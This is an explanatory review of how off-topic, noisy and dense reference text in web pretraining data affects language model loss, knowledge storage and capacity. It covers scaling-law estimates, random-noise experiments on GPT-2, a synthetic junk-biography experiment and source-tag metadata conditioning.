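# Off-topic and dense reference text in language model pretraining data: effects, detection and limits

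## How web text becomes training data, and what unrelated text could do to it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It gains most of its ability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which adjusts its parameters to better predict a very large collection of text. Most of this text comes from the web, and much of it, such as parts catalogues, tide tables, forum signatures and building standards, is unrelated to anything a user will later ask.

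Researchers disagree about whether such text makes a model worse. Most developers discard most of the text that web crawlers collect, because they believe poor text makes a poor model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that a large enough model, trained for long enough, does best with no filter at all. Two kinds of text make the question hard, because neither looks like rubbish and a page of either might be what some user needs. Off-topic text is coherent and true, but unrelated to the page it appears on or to the tests the model will face. Dense reference text packs many specific facts into few words, as an encyclopedia entry, a data table or a technical manual does.

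### Prediction, loss and perplexity

Models read and predict tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", "Paris" and the full stop might be one token each. After "The capital of France is", a half-trained model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and spread the other 0.2 over thousands of alternatives. The loss on each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss on "Paris" is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If the model then gives the full stop a probability of 0.5, the loss there is 0.69, and the average over the two tokens is 0.46. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here about 1.58. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

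Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The calculation does not depend on whether a token is worth predicting, so irrelevant text could affect the model too. A serial number in a parts catalogue produces a loss and a parameter change just as "Paris" does, and its loss is usually larger because the words before it give little clue to the digits.

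Mohri and colleagues put the loss of a uniform guess over their whole vocabulary at about 10.8, a perplexity of some 49,000. By comparison, the formula at the end of this section gives a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 a loss just under 2, a perplexity of about seven. Experimenters measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and what counts as harm depends on which text they choose. A model trained on a million parts catalogues will predict the next one better, so testing whether the catalogues did harm means measuring its loss on other kinds of text.

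### From crawled page to training sequence

The usual starting point for web training data is Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that two weeks of crawling that month yielded 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (a host is one site name, such as www.example.org). Common Crawl chooses where to crawl mainly by harmonic centrality, a score for how few link-steps separate a host from the rest of the web. This score has little to do with the page quality that model builders want. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared how thoroughly the crawler covered each of 5.65 million hosts with the share of that host's pages that passed a strict quality filter, and found a correlation of −0.08. It also found that roughly half of the variation in quality scores lies between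 hosts and the rest within them, so a list of good and bad sites can only partly separate good pages from bad ones.

Next, an extraction program strips the menus, hidden elements and styling from a page's HTML and keeps what it classifies as the main text. The choice of extractor has a large effect on which pages survive later filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors over the same pages, applied identical filters afterwards, and found that only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one extractor. The older tool jusText classifies each block of a page by features such as its length, link density and share of common function words. None of these features concerns topic, so a long prose passage from an engineering manual passes this kind of test wherever it appears. Data tables do poorly on these features, and jusText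 generally drops them.

Models can do worse on questions about tables when text extraction loses tables from their training data. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, 20% of them from pages with data tables, and tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained with the extractor that best preserved tables scored 11.9, while the one trained with jusText scored 1.6. So models can learn something from at least one form of dense reference text that they do not learn from ordinary web prose, if extraction leaves that text intact.

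Filters then remove most of the crawl, dropping whole documents or passages within them. Some filters use hand-written rules about length, language or repetition, and others use a classifier to estimate quality. On a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues found that one standard set of rules, RefinedWeb, left 13% of the tokens. The full pipeline used to build DCLM-Baseline, a popular open dataset, left 2.1%.

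Deduplication removes repeated documents, which are common on the web. *CuraWeb* (2026) built a dataset from twelve years of Common Crawl. It computed a digital fingerprint of every English document and kept one copy of each, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Exact matching misses pages that differ only by a date or a name, so many pipelines also search for near-duplicates. The order of the stages varies. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, puts deduplication after the rule-based filters and before the model-based ones. Without deduplication, an off-topic manual copied across a thousand sites would appear in the training data a thousand times as often as a manual found on one site.

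Mixing sets how much of each source goes into training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a list of weights, one per source, that add up to one. Each weight, or mixing ratio, is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that source, and it doesn't have to be proportional to the source's size. The 2022 model Chinchilla drew 45% of its tokens from one large web collection and 1% from Wikipedia, but Wikipedia is so small that this 1% amounted to 3.4 epochs, or full passes, over its text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a recent open recipe of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web and much of the rest from code and mathematical sources.

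The last step is packing. Training software works on sequences of one fixed length (1,024 tokens in the experiments of Mohri and colleagues), but documents vary in length, so the pipeline joins short ones end to end and splits long ones. A sequence can therefore contain a recipe followed by a pump manual. Unless the software blocks attention across the boundary between them, the model predicts the manual's text using the recipe as context.

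### Four things that go by the name of junk

In experiments, "junk data" means text that someone added because it ought to be useless. The label covers at least four different things.

- Random characters follow no language at all. Mohri and colleagues made theirs by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and drawing from them at random, which gives strings like "htb hqovl bwdws wesqae".
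- Scrambled text consists of real documents with the words in random order. The grammar is gone, but "France" and "Paris" still turn up in the same document.
- True but off-topic text is correct and readable. It is simply about something else, like a table of pipe-flange dimensions in the middle of a cookery page.
- False text reads like good text and gives wrong information, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen".

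False text works differently from the other three, and a little probability theory shows why. Every training example pairs an input x, the preceding text, with an answer y, the token that came next. Let p describe the useful text, q the junk, and λ the junk's share of the examples. A perfect learner with unlimited data and capacity would end up with

P(y | x) = [(1 − λ) p(x) p(y | x) + λ q(x) q(y | x)] / [(1 − λ) p(x) + λ q(x)]

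If the input x never occurs in the junk, then q(x) = 0. Both λ terms with q vanish, the rest cancels, and P(y | x) equals p(y | x), which is what the model would have learned without the junk. Flange tables do not contain the words "The capital of France is", so no quantity of them can change what this ideal learner predicts after those words. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the right answer to each input the same. False text does change the prediction, because it puts a different answer after the same input. If the corpus completes the sentence 900 times with "Paris" and 100 times with "Copenhagen", the ideal learner gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and its loss on the true answer rises from zero to 0.105. More training on the same corpus will not lower that loss, because 0.9 matches how often "Paris" completes the sentence there.

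Mohri and colleagues make the same distinction and use a similar model to derive a condition for when a filter helps. A filter improves a prediction only if, among the examples that resemble the input, it keeps wrong answers at a lower rate than right ones. Under this condition, deleting flange tables does not help a model predict the capital of France. A very strict filter could even make that prediction worse by deleting most of the pages that mention Paris.

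To estimate how much of Common Crawl is false in this sense, the same researchers took exam questions in four subjects, found pages with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 refuted it; in world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0.00. These results are somewhat reassuring, but misinformation is probably more common outside academic subjects with rare keywords.

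The distinction between changed inputs and changed answers is also less clear when the input is short. Before the first token of a document there is no preceding text, so the model cannot tell whether a scrambled document or a normal one is about to start, and training on scrambled text does change the answer to the same input. Mohri and colleagues saw this in a 330-million-parameter model trained on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl plus twice as much scrambled text. Averaged over whole documents, its loss was lower than that of a model trained without the scrambled text, but it lost that advantage on the first token alone. True off-topic text should cause a milder version of the same problem. For example, engineering tables and medical tables may continue "The standard value is" differently. All of these continuations are correct, and the model needs a longer context to tell which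 one applies.

None of this makes changed inputs harmless in practice, because real models have limited capacity and a limited number of training steps. There are five ways in which unrelated text could do harm:

- It can displace useful tokens, so that a training run of fixed length teaches less.
- It can compete for capacity, the amount of information a model can store in its parameters, if part numbers take up room that other facts needed.
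- Inside a training sequence it can distract, since the model bases each prediction on whatever came before.
- It can make training unstable, or overwrite what earlier text taught, particularly when a lot of it arrives at once or late.
- Someone can use it to plant a behaviour, for instance a backdoor, which appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt.

### What displacement alone costs

Displacement is the one harm on this list with a standard formula. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted an equation to their final losses:

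L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of natural text, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for the model's finite size, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The team then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 for this model, or about 1.937.

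Replacing 5% of the tokens (70 billion) with text from which the model learns nothing changes only D, which falls to 1.33 trillion. The third term grows by a factor of 0.95^−0.28, or 1.0145, and the loss rises by about 0.0024. This increase is 0.12% of the total loss, or just under 1% of the part that training can reduce. Perplexity rises from 6.94 to 6.95.

The published constants have a known flaw. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the equation fitted them poorly. The published exponents were rounded too coarsely, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Their refit is L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658, and it makes displacement cheaper still. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, the two versions give these increases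 in loss:

| Share of tokens replaced | Useful tokens lost | Rise in loss, 2022 constants | Rise in loss, 2024 refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14 billion | 0.0005 (0.02%) | 0.0003 (0.01%) |
| 5% | 70 billion | 0.0024 (0.12%) | 0.0014 (0.07%) |
| 20% | 280 billion | 0.0105 (0.54%) | 0.0064 (0.32%) |
| 50% | 700 billion | 0.035 (1.8%) | 0.022 (1.1%) |
| 90% | 1.26 trillion | 0.148 (7.6%) | 0.099 (5.0%) |

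The figures in the table probably have the right order of magnitude, but their last digits are unreliable. Chinchilla lies outside the range of the fitted runs, which stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and curves of this kind extrapolate badly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. Far beyond the largest run, the estimates from those curves of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

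The same 5% of junk raises the loss more in shorter runs. Under the 2022 constants, the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would rise by about 0.008, or 0.3%. The effect also depends on whether the junk replaces useful text or is added to it. If a developer extends the Chinchilla run by 74 billion tokens, with junk still at 5%, the model trains on the full 1.4 trillion useful tokens, and the junk adds computing time instead of raising the loss.

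These figures assume that useless text only wastes training steps. The formula cannot represent any other harm because N and D are in separate terms, so for a given number of tokens, the same junk raises the predicted loss of a small model and a large one by the same absolute amount. If an experiment finds a loss well above these figures, or finds that junk hurts small models more than large ones over the same number of tokens, wasted steps cannot be the whole explanation.

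## Random tokens added to GPT-2's training text

A model can learn almost nothing from random tokens except how often each one occurs, so training on them is almost entirely wasted. In *Do We Really Have to Filter Out Random Noise...*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed random tokens into the training text of GPT-2, a model design OpenAI published in 2019, and then measured the loss on clean text.

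The main model had 124 million parameters. The clean text was OpenWebText, an already filtered dataset of about 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To see what gibberish on the web looks like, the team collected pages of it and opened normal pages with the wrong character encoding. The tokens in this gibberish followed no order, but a few were much more common than the rest. The team therefore sampled its artificial noise almost evenly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,256 tokens, with extra weight on the first thousand or so. It trained one model on clean text and others on mixtures with 1%, 5% and 20% noise, for 300,000 steps each.

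The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% at 5% noise and about 1% at 20%. After 100,000 steps, a larger model with 774 million parameters reached a loss of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without it. Ru and colleagues stress that the loss rises by much less than the noise's share of the data, and report that this holds for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. This is a weak standard, since having less clean text should by itself raise the loss by only about 0.1% at 5% noise. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, also call this kind of noise narrow, and show that noise drawn from only a few different tokens can make training fail altogether.

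### Twenty-five readings of the same text

Each training step covered 655,360 tokens, and the whole run covered 196.6 billion. Without noise, the model made 24.6 passes over OpenWebText. With 5% noise it still made 23.3 passes over the clean text, and with 20% it made 19.7.

Even with the noise, the model trained on every document, but about 20 times instead of 25. A model learns much less from its twentieth pass over a page than from its first. In a run with only one pass over the data, 20% noise would have replaced a fifth of the documents.

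Even so, the loss rose slightly more than displacement alone predicts. If all 196.6 billion tokens had been fresh text, the two versions of the scaling formula would predict a rise of 0.003 to 0.004 at 5% noise and 0.013 to 0.018 at 20%. For a loss near 2.9, which is typical of a GPT-2 model this size, the observed rises are about 0.006 and 0.03. Repetition should have made them smaller than the formula predicts. The noise may therefore have raised the loss slightly in a second way, perhaps by taking up capacity. The evidence for this is weak because the team trained only one model per setting and so could not tell how much the loss varies by chance.

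### When fitting the noise does not pay

Ru and colleagues explain the small effect with the same kind of mixture as in the previous section. If P_c is the distribution of clean text, P_n that of noise and α the noise's share, the model trains on

P_m = α P_n + (1 − α) P_c

Let p_c be the typical probability that a model trained on clean text gives to the correct next token of clean text (e to the power of minus its loss), and p_n the same for noise. Now suppose that training on the mixture lowers p_c by a small amount ε and in return raises p_n by ε/k. The number k is an exchange rate: when it is large, the model gives up a lot on clean text for a small gain on noise. The average log-probability over the mixture changes by

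α ln(1 + ε / (k p_n)) + (1 − α) ln(1 − ε / p_c)

The first term is the gain on noise and the second is the loss on clean text. The total is negative for every positive ε if

α ≤ k p_n / (p_c + k p_n)

This is the first part of the paper's Proposition 1. Below that share of noise, no such trade helps, and the model that was best for clean text is also best for the mixture. Above it, the best trade is ε = α p_c − (1 − α) k p_n. This is zero at the threshold and grows smoothly from there, so crossing the threshold does not cause a sudden collapse.

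Whether a given share of noise falls below the threshold depends on k. A loss of 2.9 means p_c is about 0.055, and a uniform guess over the vocabulary gives p_n = 1/50,256. With these values, a noise share of 5% is below the threshold if k is at least 146, and a share of 20% if k is at least 691. k is probably large, because a model that already guesses uniformly on random tokens can hardly improve on them, even by getting worse at predicting clean text. Ru and colleagues estimated k during training and found it well above one, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish that k is as high as 691.

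The proposition takes p_n from a model that has never seen noise, whereas this estimate took it from a model that had trained on the noisy mixture for 10,000 steps. The difference matters because a model that has never seen noise predicts it worse than if it gave every token equal probability. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, found that an ordinary GPT-2 model had an average loss of 13.6 on short runs of random tokens, against 10.8 for equal probabilities. Training on noise can therefore teach a model to recognise it and spread its guesses. This should do very little harm to the model's predictions on clean text, provided it can tell the two apart.

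The proposition covers only the best possible model for the mixture, not models from training runs of limited length, so a small rise in loss below the threshold would not contradict it.

### Do clean text and noise ever start the same way?

The proof assumes that no prefix (the text before the token to be predicted) occurs in both clean text and noise. This is nearly true for random tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion three-token strings, and 8 billion tokens of text contain at most 8 billion of them. A string drawn uniformly at random therefore has less than a 1 in 15,000 chance of appearing in OpenWebText, so three tokens are almost always enough to distinguish noise from text. The experiment's setup made this even easier. The team appended the noise to the end of the dataset, and their training program picked windows of 1,024 tokens at random positions, so nearly every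 window was all text or all noise.

Unlike random tokens, fluent reference text shares many short phrases with other text. The two will seldom share a prefix of several hundred tokens, but a neural network makes similar predictions for similar prefixes, which is how it can predict new text. What it learns from one kind of text can therefore affect its predictions on another, even without an exact match.

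Yuan and colleagues tested a case in which the prefixes do coincide. They cut OpenWebText into stretches of 32 tokens and replaced 10% of them with either random tokens or a GPT-2 model's continuation of the preceding human text. They trained new GPT-2 models on about 1 billion tokens of each version. Random tokens raised the loss on clean text by 0.025 to 0.028. Generated text raised it by 0.018 when the generator always chose the most probable token, and by 0.009 when it sampled more freely.

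The fluent text did less harm, even though it completely violated the assumption. This fits the formula for a perfect learner, because text sampled from a good language model continues a sentence much as a person might. A generator that always picks the top token produces less varied text, which did twice as much harm.

Yuan and colleagues also found that fluent text misleads a trained model more than random tokens do, at least for the next token. They measured the model's loss on the first human token after each replaced stretch. Random tokens raised that loss by 6.4, and generated text raised it by 8.7 to 9.6. An off-topic passage in the middle of a page could have the same effect, although they tested only short stretches of generated text.

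### Accuracy and loss moved differently

A low loss does not guarantee that a model is useful, so Ru and colleagues also tested their models on four classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on customer reviews and one on the topics of newsgroup posts. They froze each GPT-2 model and trained a small classifier on its internal representation of the text. On the simpler film-review task, the model trained without noise scored 86.71% with a one-layer classifier and 87.36% with a two-layer one.

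Near-uniform noise barely changed average accuracy, but Gaussian noise lowered it by 1.5%. The token numbers in the Gaussian noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500, so about 95% of the tokens came from 2,000 neighbouring entries in the vocabulary. Gaussian noise had a smaller effect on loss than near-uniform noise, so an experimenter who looked only at loss would have misjudged which kind reduced accuracy more.

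It is unclear why Gaussian noise did more harm. One difference is that it gives a model more to learn, since the lowest possible average loss is about 7.6 on Gaussian noise and 10.8 on uniform noise. But only one model was trained with Gaussian noise, and an effect of 1.5% is small enough that a repeat could give a different result.

The team also proposed a fix that needs no access to the model's parameters. It adds small random disturbances to the model's representation of a text and trains the classifier so that its gradients, the directions in which training would adjust it, stay similar despite the disturbances. With a one-layer classifier, this raised the average accuracy of Meta's Llama-3-8B on four other tasks from 75.51% to 77.10%. The same method might help any classifier, and nobody has a noise-free Llama to compare with, so the gain does not show that random noise had damaged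 Llama.

### A gain on arXiv and Wikipedia text

The models trained on noisy data did better than the clean one on text from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and from Wikipedia. The noise therefore did not harm performance on all text, and the exceptions include the kind of dense text that filters may remove.

One possible reason is that noise makes a model less likely to memorise text it trains on many times. Two 2026 studies tested a related technique, which replaces random tokens in the training text.

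- *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared replacement rates of 5%, 15% and 30%. All three beat training on unaltered text, and 15% gave the lowest loss, 3.841, on the 28th pass.
- Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, found that replacement lowered the final loss on nine of ten real corpora. On Korean and Japanese web text, it removed about a third of the rise in loss that sets in once a model starts to memorise.

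These results do not apply directly to the GPT-2 experiment. Token replacement makes each reading of a page slightly different, whereas the noise in the GPT-2 experiment sat in separate windows and left the clean text intact. The noise did reduce how often the models read the clean text, but if memorisation had been the main problem, this should have lowered the loss on unseen OpenWebText, which instead rose. The noise may have kept the models from adapting too closely to the style of OpenWebText. With only one run per setting, chance could also explain the outcome.

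### Heavier noise, and a synthetic warm-up against it

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, tested noise shares of up to 50% and tried to make models less sensitive to it. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on C4, a large filtered web dataset, and replaced a given share of the training sequences with uniformly random tokens. The runs were short, at 655 million or 1.31 billion tokens including the noise. These are the losses on clean text for the unprotected model, averaged over three runs:

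| Share of noise | Loss after 655 million tokens | Rise | Loss after 1.31 billion tokens | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.627 | – | 3.506 | – |
| 10% | 3.659 | 0.032 (0.9%) | 3.529 | 0.023 (0.7%) |
| 30% | 3.719 | 0.092 (2.5%) | 3.582 | 0.076 (2.2%) |
| 50% | 3.818 | 0.191 (5.3%) | 3.656 | 0.150 (4.3%) |

In these runs, 10% noise did almost as much harm as 20% did in the GPT-2 experiment. This is expected if noise does harm mainly by displacing other text, because these runs used only a small part of C4 and each noisy sequence replaced text that the model had not been trained on.

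The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the rise in loss came from noise displacing real text. The longer run with 50% noise and the shorter run with none both contained 655 million tokens of real text, and their losses were 3.656 and 3.627. Training on less real text therefore accounts for about 0.121 of the total rise of 0.150, leaving only 0.029 for any other effect of the noise. The split is approximate because the two runs also had different learning-rate schedules.

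The proposed protection is a brief stage before pretraining, called pre-pre-training. The model trains for 500 steps, about 33 million tokens, on synthetic sequences from 1,000 recurrent neural networks, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The networks' parameters are random and stay fixed, so the output looks like gibberish, but each token depends on the ones before it. This dependence matters, because almost all of the benefit disappeared when the researchers substituted sequences that kept only the statistics of single tokens, pairs or triples.

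After this warm-up and the shorter run, the loss was 3.603 with no noise and 3.761 with 50% noise, both lower than without the warm-up. Much of the gain is unrelated to noise, since the model trained on clean text also improved. The warm-up reduced the loss added by 50% noise from 0.191 to 0.158 in the shorter run, but only from 0.150 to 0.140 in the longer run. At 10% noise in the longer run, the added loss was 0.023 with or without the warm-up. The method seems to help training in general more than it protects against noise, and the benefit specific to noise shrinks as training goes on.

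A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1.64 billion tokens showed a similar pattern. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, 15% noise raised perplexity from 113.7 to 159.7 without the warm-up and from 76.5 to 94.2 with it. At that noise level, the model with the warm-up needed 49% fewer pretraining tokens to match the final loss of the model without it.

Guo and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one. During training on noisy data, unprotected models relied more and more on earlier noise tokens to predict later ones, even though the noise contained no pattern. Warmed-up models did this less within the first 2,000 steps of pretraining, mostly in their later layers.

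To test the method on real web noise, the team scored pages from FineWeb, another web dataset, with a separate language model and kept the third with the highest loss as the noisy set. The warm-up helped more on this set than on the third with the lowest loss. One page in the noisy set lists the address and branch codes of a bank in a Rajasthan village, information that has few uses but that someone sending money there would need.

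## Useful facts buried among facts seen once

A model can easily treat random tokens differently from normal text, but this is harder with a page of obscure facts, which reads like any other page. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on data that included junk in the form of well-formed biographies of invented people, most of whom appeared only about once in the shorter runs. This junk resembles dense reference text far more than random tokens do, and it did far more harm. When it made up seven eighths of the training text, models stored as little as a twentieth of the useful facts they would have stored without it, even though they read those facts just as often.

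### Counting what a model knows

Each invented person has a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program picks these at random, except for the city of work, which is determined by the employer. It then writes a biography by choosing one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and putting the sentences in random order. A model can therefore train on 1,000 different biographies of the same person, each of which counts as one exposure.

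Random choice makes it possible to say exactly how much information a biography holds. Recording one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits, and a birth date takes 16. With the other attributes and a pronoun, the total is 47.6 bits per person. To measure how much of this a model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li add up its loss on the tokens that carry facts and ignore the filler around them. For N people and a model with P parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

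R = N [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's total loss is p₁ on a person's name and p₂ on their attributes. The second term ranges from zero, when the model predicts the attributes at random (p₂ = ln S₀), to 47.6 bits, when it predicts them all perfectly (p₂ = 0). Learning which names are in the data adds about 9.6 bits per person for a set of 200,000 people.

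GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on facts about people, stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each person's facts, and about 1 bit after 100. The facts about 200,000 people amount to 11.4 million bits, so a model needs roughly 6 million parameters to learn them in 1,000 exposures and twice as many to learn them in 100. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

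Later estimates vary. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) tried to reproduce the figure of 2 bits and got about 1.6. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter, but in models that memorised uniformly random data instead of facts in sentences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4. The exact figure matters little for the junk experiment because it applies the same measure to models with and without junk.

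### Seven parts junk to one part useful

In the junk experiment, one eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of between 50,000 and 1 million useful people. The other seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other people. The two groups differed only in how often each person appeared. Each 512-token training sequence contained only one kind of biography, but mixing both kinds within a sequence gave similar results.

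The useful people still had 100 exposures each, so the run with junk was eight times as long as the run without it. The junk displaced nothing, and a formula that counts only useful tokens would predict no harm at all. These are the results, with the bits per parameter worked out from the baseline of about 1:

| Exposures per useful person | Junk share | Length of training, relative to the first row | Fall in useful capacity, relative to the first row | Useful bits per parameter (approximate) |
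| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | none | 1 | – | 1 |
| 100 | 87.5% | 8 | up to 20 times | 0.05 |
| 300 | 87.5% | 24 | 3 times | 0.33 |
| 600 | 87.5% | 48 | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 87.5% | 80 | 1.3 times | 0.77 |

The last row looks better than it is because it is compared with 100 exposures. Without junk, 1,000 exposures give about 2 bits per parameter, so the junk cut useful capacity by a factor of about 2.6 even in the longest run.

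Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the large fall at 100 exposures, because Allen-Zhu and Li tried three to five learning rates for each of those runs and reported the best result. The longer runs are a narrower test because, to save computing time, the team limited them to 500,000 useful people at 300 and 600 exposures and 200,000 at 1,000.

### Slower learning, with room to spare

The junk is unlikely to have filled the models' storage, because a model stores very little about a person it has seen only once. Allen-Zhu and Li note that each junk person appeared only 0.2 times on average in the 100-exposure run with 200,000 useful people, and 0.05 times with 50,000. These figures seem to leave out that there was seven times as much junk as useful text. Including this raises the averages to 1.4 and 0.35, which is still far too few exposures for a model to learn much about any junk person.

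The recovery in longer runs is also evidence that junk had not filled the model. Longer training brings more junk in the same proportion, so if the model had been full, we would not expect useful capacity to rise from 0.05 to 0.77 bits per parameter. Junk must mainly slow the learning of useful facts. Storage may still explain part of the remaining gap. In the 1,000-exposure run with 200,000 useful people, each junk person appeared about 14 times, often enough for the model to start learning some of them.

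When the junk, seven eighths of the tokens, described the same 1,000 people over and over, the models stored as many useful facts after 100 exposures as they did without junk. Those 1,000 people hold only about 65,000 bits, which a model can learn early in training. After that, it predicts their details well, so their biographies produce little loss and barely change the parameters. A model never learns the biographies of 100 million people that well, so they keep changing the parameters. Between appearances of a useful person's biography, some of those changes probably undo what the model has learned about that person.

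Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this kind of interference in small networks that learn a mixture of common and rare tasks. They proved a limit on how strongly the common tasks can push the parameters:

‖G‖ ≤ 2 √(λ δ)

G is the gradient from the common tasks, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on them makes to the network. δ measures how much of those tasks the network has yet to learn, and λ is a constant that depends on the tasks. As δ falls to zero, the gradient does too, and the common tasks stop overwriting what the network has learned about rare ones. In one test, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Small networks learned a little each time the task returned and lost it before the next, while larger networks kept what they had learned and built on it.

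This fits both junk results, because δ soon becomes small with 1,000 junk people but stays large with 100 million. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and only for networks much simpler than a language model, so it does not prove that interference caused the slowdown in the biography experiment.

Random tokens never become predictable either, but they did little harm beyond displacing text. Junk biographies are probably more harmful because they share their format with the useful ones. After a name and "was born on", the model should recall a date if the biography is useful and spread its guesses if it is junk. It has only the name to go on, and the junk uses 100 million of the 160 million possible names, so the model can't distinguish the two by the form of a name and has to memorise a name before it can treat that person differently.

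### Marking the useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li removed most of the harm by putting the same special token in front of every useful biography and leaving the junk as it was. At 100 exposures, useful capacity was then 2 times lower than without junk, instead of 20 times lower. At 300 exposures, it matched the capacity that models trained without junk reached after 100.

The token had no meaning at the start of training, so the models had to learn that the biographies after it were worth remembering and the others were not. Since the token neither removed junk nor added storage, its success is further evidence that the junk mainly slowed learning. Marking the junk instead also worked, but this is less practical on the web, where junk comes from many sites. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested putting a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of every web document and letting the model learn which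 sites are rich in knowledge.

### Source tags on real web text

Several teams have since tested tags on real text, a method called metadata conditioning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They used plain text for the rest so that the model would also work without tags. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, averaged 56.7 on ten tests, against 55.7 for a model trained on the same data without tags. The untagged model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

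Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same score. As with the special token, the tag's content did not matter as long as it grouped documents together. The tags improved test scores but not perplexity on held-out text, which was 13.3 with tags and 13.2 without.

Others have only partly reproduced the benefit. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset filtered for educational value. When the test prompt included five worked examples, a model trained with full web addresses as tags needed only 60 billion tokens to match the untagged model's final score. With no examples, the final scores were nearly equal, at 46.9 and 46.7. They also tried Gao and colleagues' schedule, which ends with plain text, and found no benefit, possibly because the data and test software were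 different.

A plausible explanation for the need for longer prompts is that a model that has always had a tag in training gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words, and five worked examples give it more text to infer from. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used text generated from artificial grammars, found that tags can even lower performance.

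More detailed tags seem to work better. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues compared fine-grained quality scores with the same scores rounded to three levels. The fine-grained scores saved about as many tokens as web addresses did, while the rounded scores saved none. In the biography experiment, by contrast, a tag with only two states was enough. One likely reason for the difference is that FineWeb-Edu already excluded the worst pages, so the three levels only separated good text from slightly better text.

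Tags can also help when the right answer depends on the source. For example, the answer to "Which agency releases census numbers?" differs by country. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with or without tags for web address, country and continent. They then asked each model the same question twice, supplying a different country each time, and counted how often the model shifted towards the right answer for both countries. Training with tags raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% in models with 3 billion.

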